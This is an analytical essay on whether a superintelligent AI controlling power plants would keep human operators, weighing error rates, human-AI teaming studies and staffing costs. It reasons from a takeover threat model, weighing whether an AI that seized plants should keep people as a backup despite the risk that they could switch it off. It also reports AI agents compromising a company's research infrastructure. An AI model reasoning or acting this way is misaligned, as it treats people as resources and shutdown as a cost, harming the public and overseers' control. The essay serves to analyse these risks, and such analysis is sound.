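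The figures on grid protection are more useful because they include a denominator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which regulates grid reliability, tracks how often protection equipment misoperates, meaning that it trips without need, trips too slowly or fails to trip. The rate is the number of misoperations divided by all protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). ReliabilityFirst, which oversees one of NERC's regions, recorded 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations there in 2024, or 7.2 per cent. WECC reported 4.55 per cent for the western grid that year, the lowest in five years, and 4.3 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6 per cent for a third region in 2024.

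When protection equipment acts, it acts wrongly about one time in 14 to 23. This rate doesn't count the long periods when a relay correctly does nothing. Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, which usually do less damage than leaving a fault on the line. In the last quarter of 2025, the western grid had six of the more serious misoperations, in which equipment tripped too slowly or not at all.

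ReliabilityFirst attributed 39 per cent of its misoperations to human error and 44 per cent to equipment failure. The human errors are mostly made by engineers and technicians rather than by operators under pressure. In the western grid, the largest single cause in 2024 was incorrect settings, at 41 per cent. An engineer calculates a relay's settings long before the fault occurs, and a superintelligence should be far better at this than people. Another common cause is the "as-left" error, in which a technician leaves equipment in the wrong state after finishing a job. Better calculations would not prevent that, although an AI that checked the relay's state remotely might catch it.

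### Why "most accidents involve human error" is not an error rate

A figure such as 66 to 80 per cent describes only accidents that happened. Working out how often people fail also requires knowing how many chances they had to fail. For example, a widely quoted analysis by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) assigned the critical reason for 94 per cent of crashes to the driver, but Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. Drivers can be behind almost every crash and still be very reliable per mile, because they do nearly all the driving.

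The percentage also omits the accidents that people prevent. Suppose a plant has 1,000 disturbances a year that would each cause an accident if nobody acted. Operators handle 990 correctly, and the other ten end in accidents, eight of them because of an operator's mistake. Human error would then be involved in 80 per cent of accidents, yet removing the operators without replacing them would raise the number of accidents from ten to 1,000. A machine would do better only if it handled more than 990 of the disturbances correctly, and the 80 per cent figure does not show whether it could.

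The label "human error" may also hide bad design. In the Three Mile Island accident, a control panel light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, but the operators believed it was shut and that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. That was a mistake, but a light that showed the valve's actual position might have prevented it.

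It is hard even to say who made the mistake in the Spanish blackout. Before it, operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to calm swings in power between regions. The procedure worked, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* observes that it also made the high voltage worse. One could blame the operators who carried out the procedure, the engineers who wrote it, the regulators who let the Spanish grid run close to the voltage at which plants disconnect, or the owners of badly configured plants. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

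An AI designing its own plants could remove many of these traps, but that would help human operators too. So the fair comparison is between a machine and a person in a well-designed control room.

### How machines fail

NERC's measure of generating capacity lost to breakdowns rose to 9.2 per cent in 2025, from a historical norm that rarely exceeded 8 per cent, according to Utility Dive. Coal and combined-cycle gas plants caused most of the rise. These boiler and turbine failures would happen whoever was at the controls.

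Software fails differently from people, because every copy has the same fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. Many of the computers could not restart properly, so technicians had to delete a file by hand on each one.

This weakens the usual defence against failure, which is to install spares. Suppose a controller fails on demand with probability 0.01. Two independent controllers both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Engineers allow for shared faults by assuming that some fraction β of failures affects every unit at once. With β at 10 per cent, the probability that both fail is about

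0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

or roughly one in 900, about eleven times worse. A third identical controller would barely help, since the shared faults would remain.

Human crews also share faults through common training and procedures, but a thousand operators seldom make the same mistake at the same time. A superintelligence running every plant with copies of itself would have more reason to worry about simultaneous mistakes than a company with many crews. It could reduce this risk by using controllers of different designs or testing updates on a few plants first, though either would take some extra work.

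### AI agents at operational work

The controllers on today's grids are narrow devices, so the performance of AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step work on computers, is a better guide to how AI might replace an operator's judgement. Some of the best figures come from AI companies' own research departments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, from 1 August to 18 October, the estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

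Monitoring a training run for signs of trouble is quite like monitoring a turbine. A 21 per cent failure rate can't be compared directly with a human error probability of 0.003, because the first is for a whole task and the second is for one action. If a monitoring task had 50 steps and any error made it fail, 79 per cent success would mean an error rate of about 0.005 per step, not far from the handbook's figure for people. If it had ten steps, the error rate would be 0.023, nearly eight times the human one. OpenAI's figures don't show which is closer. Both estimates also assume that no errors are corrected, but an agent, like a person, may notice an error and fix it.

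The rise in the agents' success rate is clearer than its level. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the agents' own improvement could be smaller. In earlier data from the company, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

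People still make many of the final decisions. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives an example from the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement.

Some of the agents' failures would worry any plant owner. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that pre-release tests had missed, and how the company suspended access to it. Help Net Security reports that in July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. A human engineer who did this would count as a saboteur. An AI that delegated the running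 of its power plants to lesser agents would need to control those agents too, so removing people would not remove the risk of disloyal operators.

Although none of this limits a superintelligence, the figures show that today's AI is close to replacing operators' judgement in watching for problems, but further from replacing it in building the systems that keep a service running.

### Driverless cars: a comparison per mile

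Serious accidents at power plants are too rare for a good comparison of human and AI operators. Driving is the best substitute, because people and machines do the same job on the same streets and crashes are common enough to count. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published crash data from 127 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in four US cities up to September 2025. By its figures, its cars had roughly 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers, and their rate of serious-injury crashes was about 90 per cent lower.

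Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, including those that another driver causes. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, giving more weight to the streets its cars use most. It then adds an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human rate and whose size is debatable.

Critics also object that Waymo analyses its own record, although its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller. A study with the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers did. Compared with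 drivers of recent models, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. Waymo employees co-wrote that study too, but insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

Deaths are harder to compare. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles (−ln(0.05) ÷ 1.2 × 100 million) to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. The 127 million miles are only about half that, and most were on city streets, whereas the national figure also includes motorways and country roads.

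Waymo's cars have also shared faults, as identical machines do. In December 2025 the company recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Later that month a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. The cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked the streets. This is a bad precedent for an AI that runs power plants, because its machines would most need to work on their own when the grid was down.

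The remote staff respond to requests from the cars but do not steer them. Early in 2026, Waymo said about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000, or one person for every 43 cars. Other workers clean, charge and repair the cars. Automation has removed nearly all the driving from Waymo's human work and prevented most of the injuries that human driving would have caused. The work left for people is a small amount of judgement and a good deal of manual labour.

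### Where each charge holds

People are too slow for anything that must happen within about a minute, such as stopping runaway voltage. Machines already do most of this work, and Spain's hand-switched reactors were an exception that the panel wants to end. When there are hours to act, an AI would still gain from quicker analysis and coordination.

The case that humans are more error-prone is strongest for repetitive, well-defined work such as reading gauges, calculating relay settings and following long checklists. People slip once every few hundred actions in such work, and machines can do it with fewer errors or check it easily. The case is weaker for unfamiliar faults. Half the crews at Halden were too slow when the signs misled them, but the automatic defences in Spain also failed in an unfamiliar situation. This doesn't settle whether human improvisation would still help an AI that is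 much better at diagnosis. Neither the simulator data nor the relay statistics compare technicians with robots on the same repair job.

The evidence that human operators are less safe than machines is good for city driving but much weaker for power plants. Designers of the newest reactors already aim to make safety independent of what the staff do, so replacing the staff would make little difference to the risk of a meltdown. Human error would still reduce such a plant's output by causing needless shutdowns, and deliberate acts by operators are a separate risk.

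## Does a human add anything to a more capable AI?

Someone who is worse than an AI at a job could still improve the AI's work, for example by catching a mistake it had missed. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops being true once the AI is good enough. They cite chess, where a human and an AI together play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone, and medical diagnosis, where doctors who use AI often do worse than the AI does by itself.

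### Chess teams

For some years, chess was the best example of humans adding something to a more capable AI. Between 2005 and 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments let players use any computer help they liked. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), chess programs could already beat the best humans, but teams of a human and a computer, nicknamed centaurs, consistently finished first.

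The computer scientist Kenneth Regan later graded the moves with a newer program, Stockfish 4. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 centaur performances with 849 by computers from the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 were by centaurs. When Regan ranked the performances by how small their mistakes were on average, centaurs took slightly less than half of the top places.

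Centaurs, humans who play chess with the help of engines, were still ahead of unaided engines in 2014. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a 30-player tournament that Nickel directed. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led unaided engines by 53.5 points to 42.5, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. They played White, which moves first, in 54 of those 96 games and in 20 of their 24 wins. They only broke even against one privately built engine running on very powerful computers. Centaurs could also run several engines on several machines, so some of their lead over the other engines may have come from better equipment.

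By 2017 the lead of centaurs, humans playing with engines, had practically gone. Ozymandias, one of the players in another freestyle event that year, calculated performance ratings after 20 rounds in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. The top engine entry had 2600 and the best centaur 2589, and each drew at least 85 per cent of its games. The organisers' files mislabelled several entries, so even the 11-point difference is doubtful.

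In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, but any help they add to the engines no longer wins many games. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, says he used to win by finding opening moves whose merits lay too many moves ahead for the engines of the time to calculate. He won the 32nd world championship with just two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Players in the 34th final had finished 54 per cent of their games by August 2026, and all of those were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). A LessWrong post, *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, suggests with low confidence that people may still help by telling the computer which openings to analyse.

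The draws are good evidence that people add almost nothing to a modern engine, but weaker evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people make it worse. A player who always accepts the engine's move can do harm only by wasting time or entering the wrong move, and Nickel lists both among the centaurs' weaknesses. But a player who often overrules a much stronger engine will lose games that the engine would have drawn.

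The centaurs' most useful skill was often choosing between programs that recommended different moves. A program now makes that choice too, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much this kind of choice can achieve by pairing Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two picked different moves, a third program chose between them. With a win worth one point and a draw half a point, Maia averaged 0.40 points a game against Stockfish, and a Leela of similar strength averaged 0.35. Together they averaged 0.54 with the best practical chooser. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, no practical chooser did better than Leela alone.

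An idealised chooser, which could foresee how both partners and their opponent would play, still gained a lot from Maia's moves. Maia, the weaker player, therefore had some good ideas that the stronger one lacked, but the choosers without that foresight couldn't pick them out. Maia is also a program, so an AI would not need a human to get human-style ideas.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern as saying that centaurs, or human-AI teams, were useful for barely a decade in chess and for a year at best in Go. A commenter replied that one can't easily generalise from games with limited options and full information. Running a power plant involves neither, so studies of professional work are a better guide.

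### Doctors and other professionals

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, is the best-known evidence for the claim about doctors. Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, those without it had a median of 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

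That comparison favoured the AI more than it appears to. The researchers had refined GPT-4's instructions, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and eight of the 50 had never used such a model. Clinicians had also already examined the patients and summarised the findings, so even the "AI alone" relied on human work. The doctors may have gained so little because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that this explanation and the others are untested.

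Doctors did better in later trials. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, tested a version of GPT-4 set up to work as a partner in diagnosis. Doctors scored about 85 per cent if they saw its opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent for those with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, although its lead over the teams was small enough to be due to chance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised scores on treatment decisions by about six percentage points, to roughly the level of GPT-4 alone. Doctors can therefore learn to use most of what the AI offers, but none of these trials showed doctors with AI doing better than the AI alone.

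In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the same pattern across many kinds of work. They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes from these as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of −0.5 means the team did half a standard deviation worse.

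Teams of people and AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the teams, because luck partly decides which of the two scores higher in an experiment. Teaming up helped where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and hurt where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

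Two tasks from a single study in their collection illustrate the split. The table adds the two diagnosis trials.

| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, ordinary GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 set up as a partner | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A superintelligence would be better than people at every kind of thinking, so its case is more like the hotel reviews than the birds.

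Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they had AI agents search the literature and extract the results from 420 papers, and made only small checks themselves. Teams of people and AI again did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits a power plant in which an AI does the planning and people do the repairs, though the researchers warn that dividing the task may not be what improved the results.

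In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026, radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because the trial had no group in which the AI read the images alone, so it can't show whether radiologists improve on the AI's results.

In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision. An AI running its own power plants would have no reason to allow that. It could ask people for advice and ignore it, and if it weighed their advice correctly, the only downside would be the time and effort of asking. The losses in these studies are a reason not to let people make the final decision, but whether they would be worth consulting depends on whether they ever notice or know something the AI doesn't.

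### Unforeseen events

The best argument for keeping people is that they might help with events nobody planned for. The NRC wants operators for the same reason, even at reactors that could run without them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with this arrangement four decades ago.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. The designer's own mistakes can become a major source of trouble, and the operators are still left with every task that is too hard to automate. In practice, they watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

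When a plant is automated, its operators lose manual skills that they seldom use and forget how the process behaves. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who run a process by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has no time to prepare. When the alarm sounds, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual.

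Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. If engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions in real time. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice.

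Bainbridge's argument only partly supports keeping people. She explains why an automated plant needs something that can handle surprises, but also why a person waiting for one is badly placed to do it. A superintelligence already running the plant would know its current state and would not get bored. She did expect people to keep a substantial role, because automating some tasks costs more than the product is worth and because the public won't accept dangerous systems without people. An AI that held power over the public could ignore its objections, but would still have to consider the cost of automation.

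People have still coped with some extreme surprises. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daini, a Japanese nuclear plant a few miles south of the better-known Fukushima Daiichi. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* (2021) recounts that all four reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. Kawamura and Narabayashi report in *Emergency Response at Fukushima Daini Nuclear Power Station* that the tsunami left three of the reactors with no working system to carry the heat to the sea.

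To gain time, the staff first pumped water into the reactors from other systems. On 12 March, according to a timeline from TEPCO, the plant's owner, they also sprayed water to cool the containment and spent eight hours preparing a vent in case the pressure rose too far. AESJ, Japan's atomic energy society, notes that one outside power supply had survived. But the tsunami had wrecked equipment that powered the cooling pumps, so the staff had to bring in replacement parts and connect the pumps to a building that still had power.

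The connection took more than five miles of heavy cable, in sections over 650 feet long that weighed a ton each. Laying it would normally have taken a month with special equipment, but site superintendent Naohiro Masuda's team did it by hand in about 24 hours, according to a lecture he gave that was reported by Catholic University (2023). All the cooling systems were working again by 15 March.

Human ingenuity was necessary at Daini, but the staff were also fortunate to have any power to connect to. At Daiichi, where the tsunami knocked out nearly all power, crews improvised with car batteries and fire engines, but three reactors still melted down.

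The usual reply is that this work required general intelligence and hands, but not humans as such. Masuda's team needed intelligence to decide which pumps to save, find the parts and change the plan as conditions changed, and they needed hands to drag the cable. A superintelligence would be more intelligent than the team. It could also do the physical work if it had robots that could cross debris, carry a ton between them and connect a cable, though it may not be possible to build such robots yet. It could send them into radiation that would kill a person. The reply seems right about what the work requires, but it depends on the robots still working after the disaster. They might need to recharge from the power supply they were trying to restore, while people can work for a day on bottled water and biscuits. An AI that planned ahead could keep charged robots in a safe place for such an emergency.

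### People as a backup

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, reportedly gave an interviewer two reasons why machines might keep people. He said that it is very hard to get rid of every dependency, and that people are a kind of backup because they would eventually build advanced machines again if all the machines disappeared.

The first reason could plausibly hold for a while. Nobody has a complete list of what people do to keep a power grid running, and some of these tasks would be noticed only when people stopped doing them. But a careful AI could withdraw the staff from one plant at a time and see what broke, while it still had people to call back. Hidden dependencies on people would slow it down, but it could remove them as it found them.

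One argument for keeping people is that they could serve as a backup, because they fail in different ways from machines. A software fault or a solar storm that disabled every computer would not kill everyone. But to be useful as a backup, people would have to survive the disaster, rebuild AI, and give the new AI the same goals as the old one. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because people who had lived under a misaligned AI would try very hard to build a different one.

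Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of losing every machine is 1 in 1,000, that people rebuild AI in half of those cases, and that the new AI shares the old one's goals in one case out of ten. The chance that keeping people saves the AI's plans is then

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

An AI with plans for millions of years might think it worth feeding a small population as a backup. But people could also switch it off or build a rival. If the chance of that were above 1 in 20,000, and either outcome were as bad for the AI as the loss the backup guards against, keeping people would do it more harm than good. Spare machines in a deep vault, with the right goals already installed, would avoid this problem.

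Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer to people who think human advice would be valuable for its diversity. They write that a superintelligence could design many kinds of AI minds, which could be "far more diverse than humans". These minds could also back one another up. Copies of one model would not be enough, since they share its faults.

Using different AI models does not guarantee different mistakes. For their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI from one model family check the work of an AI from another, and they caution that the two may still make similar errors. People are not fully independent of one another either, since they belong to one species and catch the same diseases. A superintelligence could test different AI designs on the same problems and keep the ones whose mistakes overlapped least, but this would catch only the kinds of mistakes it had thought to test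 for.

Extra minds also help only if one of them checks the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between missing more cases and spending more money. In each team, a manager divided the programming among eight coders.

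With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, these three lapses statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. But more capable models did not reliably have wider gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the lapses explained less of the difference.

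The same model was more careful when it worked alone, so a blind spot shared by all the copies can't explain the gap on the sepsis task. The problem came mostly from dividing up the work, so a team of very different AIs might have it too. In a power station, each agent might manage its own pump while none checks whether the whole plant is safe.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety document for the team, which required no people. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that human groups have the same weakness, citing research on bystanders who fail to help in emergencies and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Adding people to the team would therefore not necessarily have restored the missing checks. The study covered only Claude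 models, so other AIs may behave differently.

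## Is a human operator more expensive than a machine?

A US electricity company pays roughly $700,000 a year to keep one person at a control desk day and night. A week has 168 hours, so the desk needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five to cover leave and training. Whether a machine would be cheaper depends mostly on the size of the plant. It also depends on who controls the plants, because an AI that had taken them over would not need to pay wages.

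### The cost of one control post

The median US power plant operator earned $102,040 in May 2025 and the median nuclear reactor operator $122,890, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. Employers also pay for insurance, pensions, payroll taxes and bonuses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) gives an average cost for utilities of $82.78 per hour worked, of which $59.94 is wages and paid leave. An employee therefore costs about 1.38 times the salary, and one post at an ordinary power plant costs

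5 × $102,040 × 1.38 ≈ $704,000 a year.

At a nuclear plant the figure is about $848,000.

Five people are only just enough to staff one position around the clock. Judging by what utilities spend on leave, a full-time employee works about 1,820 of the 2,080 hours they are paid for each year, so covering all 8,760 hours in a year takes 4.8 people. With five, each has about 65 hours a year left for training. The total also leaves out recruitment, supervision and the several years a new operator typically takes to become fully competent.

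The table shows the cost of one post per unit of a plant's output, on the assumption that the two nuclear plants run at 90 per cent of capacity and the gas plant at 60 per cent.

| Plant | Electricity per year | Cost of one post per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1,000 MW | 7.9 million MWh | $0.11 |
| Combined-cycle gas, 600 MW | 3.2 million MWh | $0.22 |
| Microreactor, 2 MW | 15,800 MWh | $54 |

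US wholesale electricity usually sells for $30 to $60 a megawatt-hour. At a large plant, the operator therefore costs well under 1 per cent of what the electricity is worth, and an AI would save very little by removing them. At a very small plant, staffing one post could cost as much as the plant earns.

This helps to explain why small hydro plants lost their operators early. An undated article in Water Power Magazine estimates the savings for a group of plants that would share a remote control centre. Cutting the operating staff at each plant from five to two would lower yearly operating costs by 14.5 per cent, or about $580,000. Cutting it to zero would save 36 per cent, or $1.4 million, and the new equipment would pay for itself in roughly two to five years. The plants would still need maintenance workers, though, and the 36 per cent saving depends on training them to operate the plant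 when they are there. In Canada, a single centre in Oshawa, Ontario, now controls eight plants with 48 turbines and no local operators. Its owner recovered the investment in under five years, according to Hydropower & Dams' *Low cost operations centre for eight small hydro plants in Canada*.

### A microreactor with nobody on site

The most detailed comparison is of microreactors. In 2024, engineers on a project funded by the US Department of Energy estimated how many people a microreactor would need and what it would cost to replace them with machines. They lacked detailed information about commercial designs, so they used a research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a stand-in. It produces 6 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 2 megawatts of electricity, and has roughly 250 sensors and 55 actuators (devices that move parts such as valves and control rods).

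They described four staffing models, which an owner might adopt one after another as regulators gained confidence.

| Model | People on site | People elsewhere | Yearly cost compared with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guards and operators around the clock, maintenance workers by day | Maintenance workers on call | +83% |
| 2 | Operators and maintenance workers | Security forces who come if needed | – |
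| 3 | Operators | Maintenance workers who make planned visits | −51% |
| 4 | Nobody permanently | Remote monitors and travelling operators | −82% |

Model 1 takes 22 full-time workers for each reactor, ten of whom are guards, and model 2 takes 12. The 83 per cent in the table follows from those two numbers. Model 4 takes a tenth of one worker. Half of that is the time of licensed operators who travel to the site to restart a reactor or prepare it for transport to a refuelling centre. The other half is the time of remote monitors. The only command a monitor could give would be to shut a reactor down. Each monitor would watch 20 reactors, and the engineers did not test whether one person could keep track of that many.

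To estimate the staff time in the first two models, the engineers multiplied the number of sensors by how often someone checks each one and how long a check takes. They then added the time spent adjusting the reactor's power and rounded up to whole workers and shifts. Their formula for the saving can be simplified to

yearly saving = (workers replaced × cost per worker) − (price of equipment × annuity factor) − cost of sending data.

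They put the cost per worker at $178,500 a year, including overtime, benefits, bonuses and taxes. The annuity factor turns a one-off purchase into a yearly cost. For equipment that lasts ten years, paid for with money that costs 8 per cent a year, it is

0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08^−10) ≈ 0.149,

so $1 million of equipment counts as $149,000 a year. At that rate, an owner could spend up to $6 million on equipment to remove a single five-person post and still break even.

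The saving of about 82 per cent stays large when the assumptions change. If the control equipment cost three times as much, the saving would still be 61 per cent. The exception is model 3 at very simple reactors. At a reactor with fewer than about 100 sensors, an owner who bought monitoring equipment but kept the operators would spend more than before, because the same number of people would still have to be on site.

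A reactor runs steadily for more than 99 per cent of its operating time. Unusual readings, shutdowns and restarts take up less than 1 per cent of the staff's time and cost about $20,000 a year per reactor. They are also much harder to automate than routine checks, so the engineers saw little reason to try. Bainbridge warned about this division of labour, in which the machine does the routine work and people get the rare, difficult cases. The $20,000 covers only labour. If nobody came to restart a 2-megawatt reactor, its owner would lose electricity worth perhaps $800,000 a year. An AI could probably restart it remotely, though, because the engineers required a visit for safety and security reasons and did not claim that a remote restart was impossible.

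The study counts the people who check a pump's condition but not the people who repair it. It leaves repairs to future work and also excludes engineering, purchasing, training and administration. The 82 per cent saving therefore applies only to the cost of monitoring and running the reactor.

### What an AI would count

The study's results imply that keeping the crew would save the owner money only if each worker cost less than about $31,000 a year. Model 2 costs about $2.14 million a year (12 × $178,500), so model 4 costs about $386,000. Only $18,000 of that is labour. The remaining $368,000 pays for equipment and data that replace 11.9 workers, or about $31,000 per worker.

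No US utility can hire a reactor operator for $31,000, but an AI in control would not have to pay a salary. It would only have to keep the operator alive and fit to work. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, adjusted for purchasing power. Keeping an operator healthy and trained would cost more than that, but perhaps much less than $31,000. So, at today's equipment prices, an AI that seized a plant with its crew might do better to keep the crew.

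This conclusion leaves out the operators' wages but still counts the wages included in the price of the equipment. The price of a sensor or controller is largely wages, paid to the people who design, make, install and certify it. The study's estimate included $5,000 for each signal that the controller handles, far more than the raw materials are worth. An AI that didn't pay its operators wouldn't pay its instrument makers either, and it could do the design work itself. It would have to compare the physical resources that a human operator and a machine each require.

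An adult who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day takes in energy at an average rate of about 120 watts. Industrial sensors commonly run on half a watt or less, so all 250 in the study would need about as much power as one person gets from food. A humanoid robot uses more; Tesla said its prototype used about 500 watts when walking. By this measure a person is an efficient worker, but food is a small part of the energy people use. Average energy use worldwide, including homes, transport and industry, is about 2,400 watts per person, and in the United States it is over 9,000.

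Machines have a much larger advantage in land use. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for 8 billion people, or 0.2 hectares each. In a sunny part of the United States, 0.2 hectares of land covered with solar panels would supply about 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run 40 walking robots. Crops store only a tiny share of the sunlight that falls on them, whereas a solar panel turns about a fifth of it into electricity. People could need less land if they ate less meat, but even half as much land could power 20 robots. But the AI would have to build the panels, batteries and robots, which takes materials and factories that a farm doesn't need.

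The comparison is less clear for thinking. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a paper on work after AGI, cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 and draws 700 watts. Matching one brain by this measure would take 10 to 1,000 chips, which would use 7 to 700 kilowatts before cooling. The solar power from one person's cropland would run about 28 chips, or nearly three brains at the low estimate and under 3 per cent of one brain at the high estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans use more energy than AI minds would. That may well become true, but it could be wrong by a wide margin for a whole human mind run on H100s.

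However, an AI would not need anything like a whole human mind to run a plant. The software that dispatches power stations uses a tiny fraction of the computing a human mind would require. It also works all 168 hours of the week, whereas staffing one desk for that long takes about five people, who need food and air even when off shift. An AI that ignored labour law could cover the desk with two people working 12-hour shifts every day, but tired operators make more mistakes.

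Most of the other costs of people are small or already paid. NASA plans on about 0.8 kilograms of oxygen a day for each astronaut, but oxygen is free on Earth unless an AI changes the atmosphere or puts the plant somewhere people can't breathe. Housing needs heat, water and sewers as well as floor space. An AI that took over today's workforce would inherit trained operators, and would have to pay to raise and train new ones only if it wanted human operators a generation later. That would be expensive, since it takes some 18 years to raise a person and several more to train a competent operator, while an AI can copy a skill to another computer in minutes.

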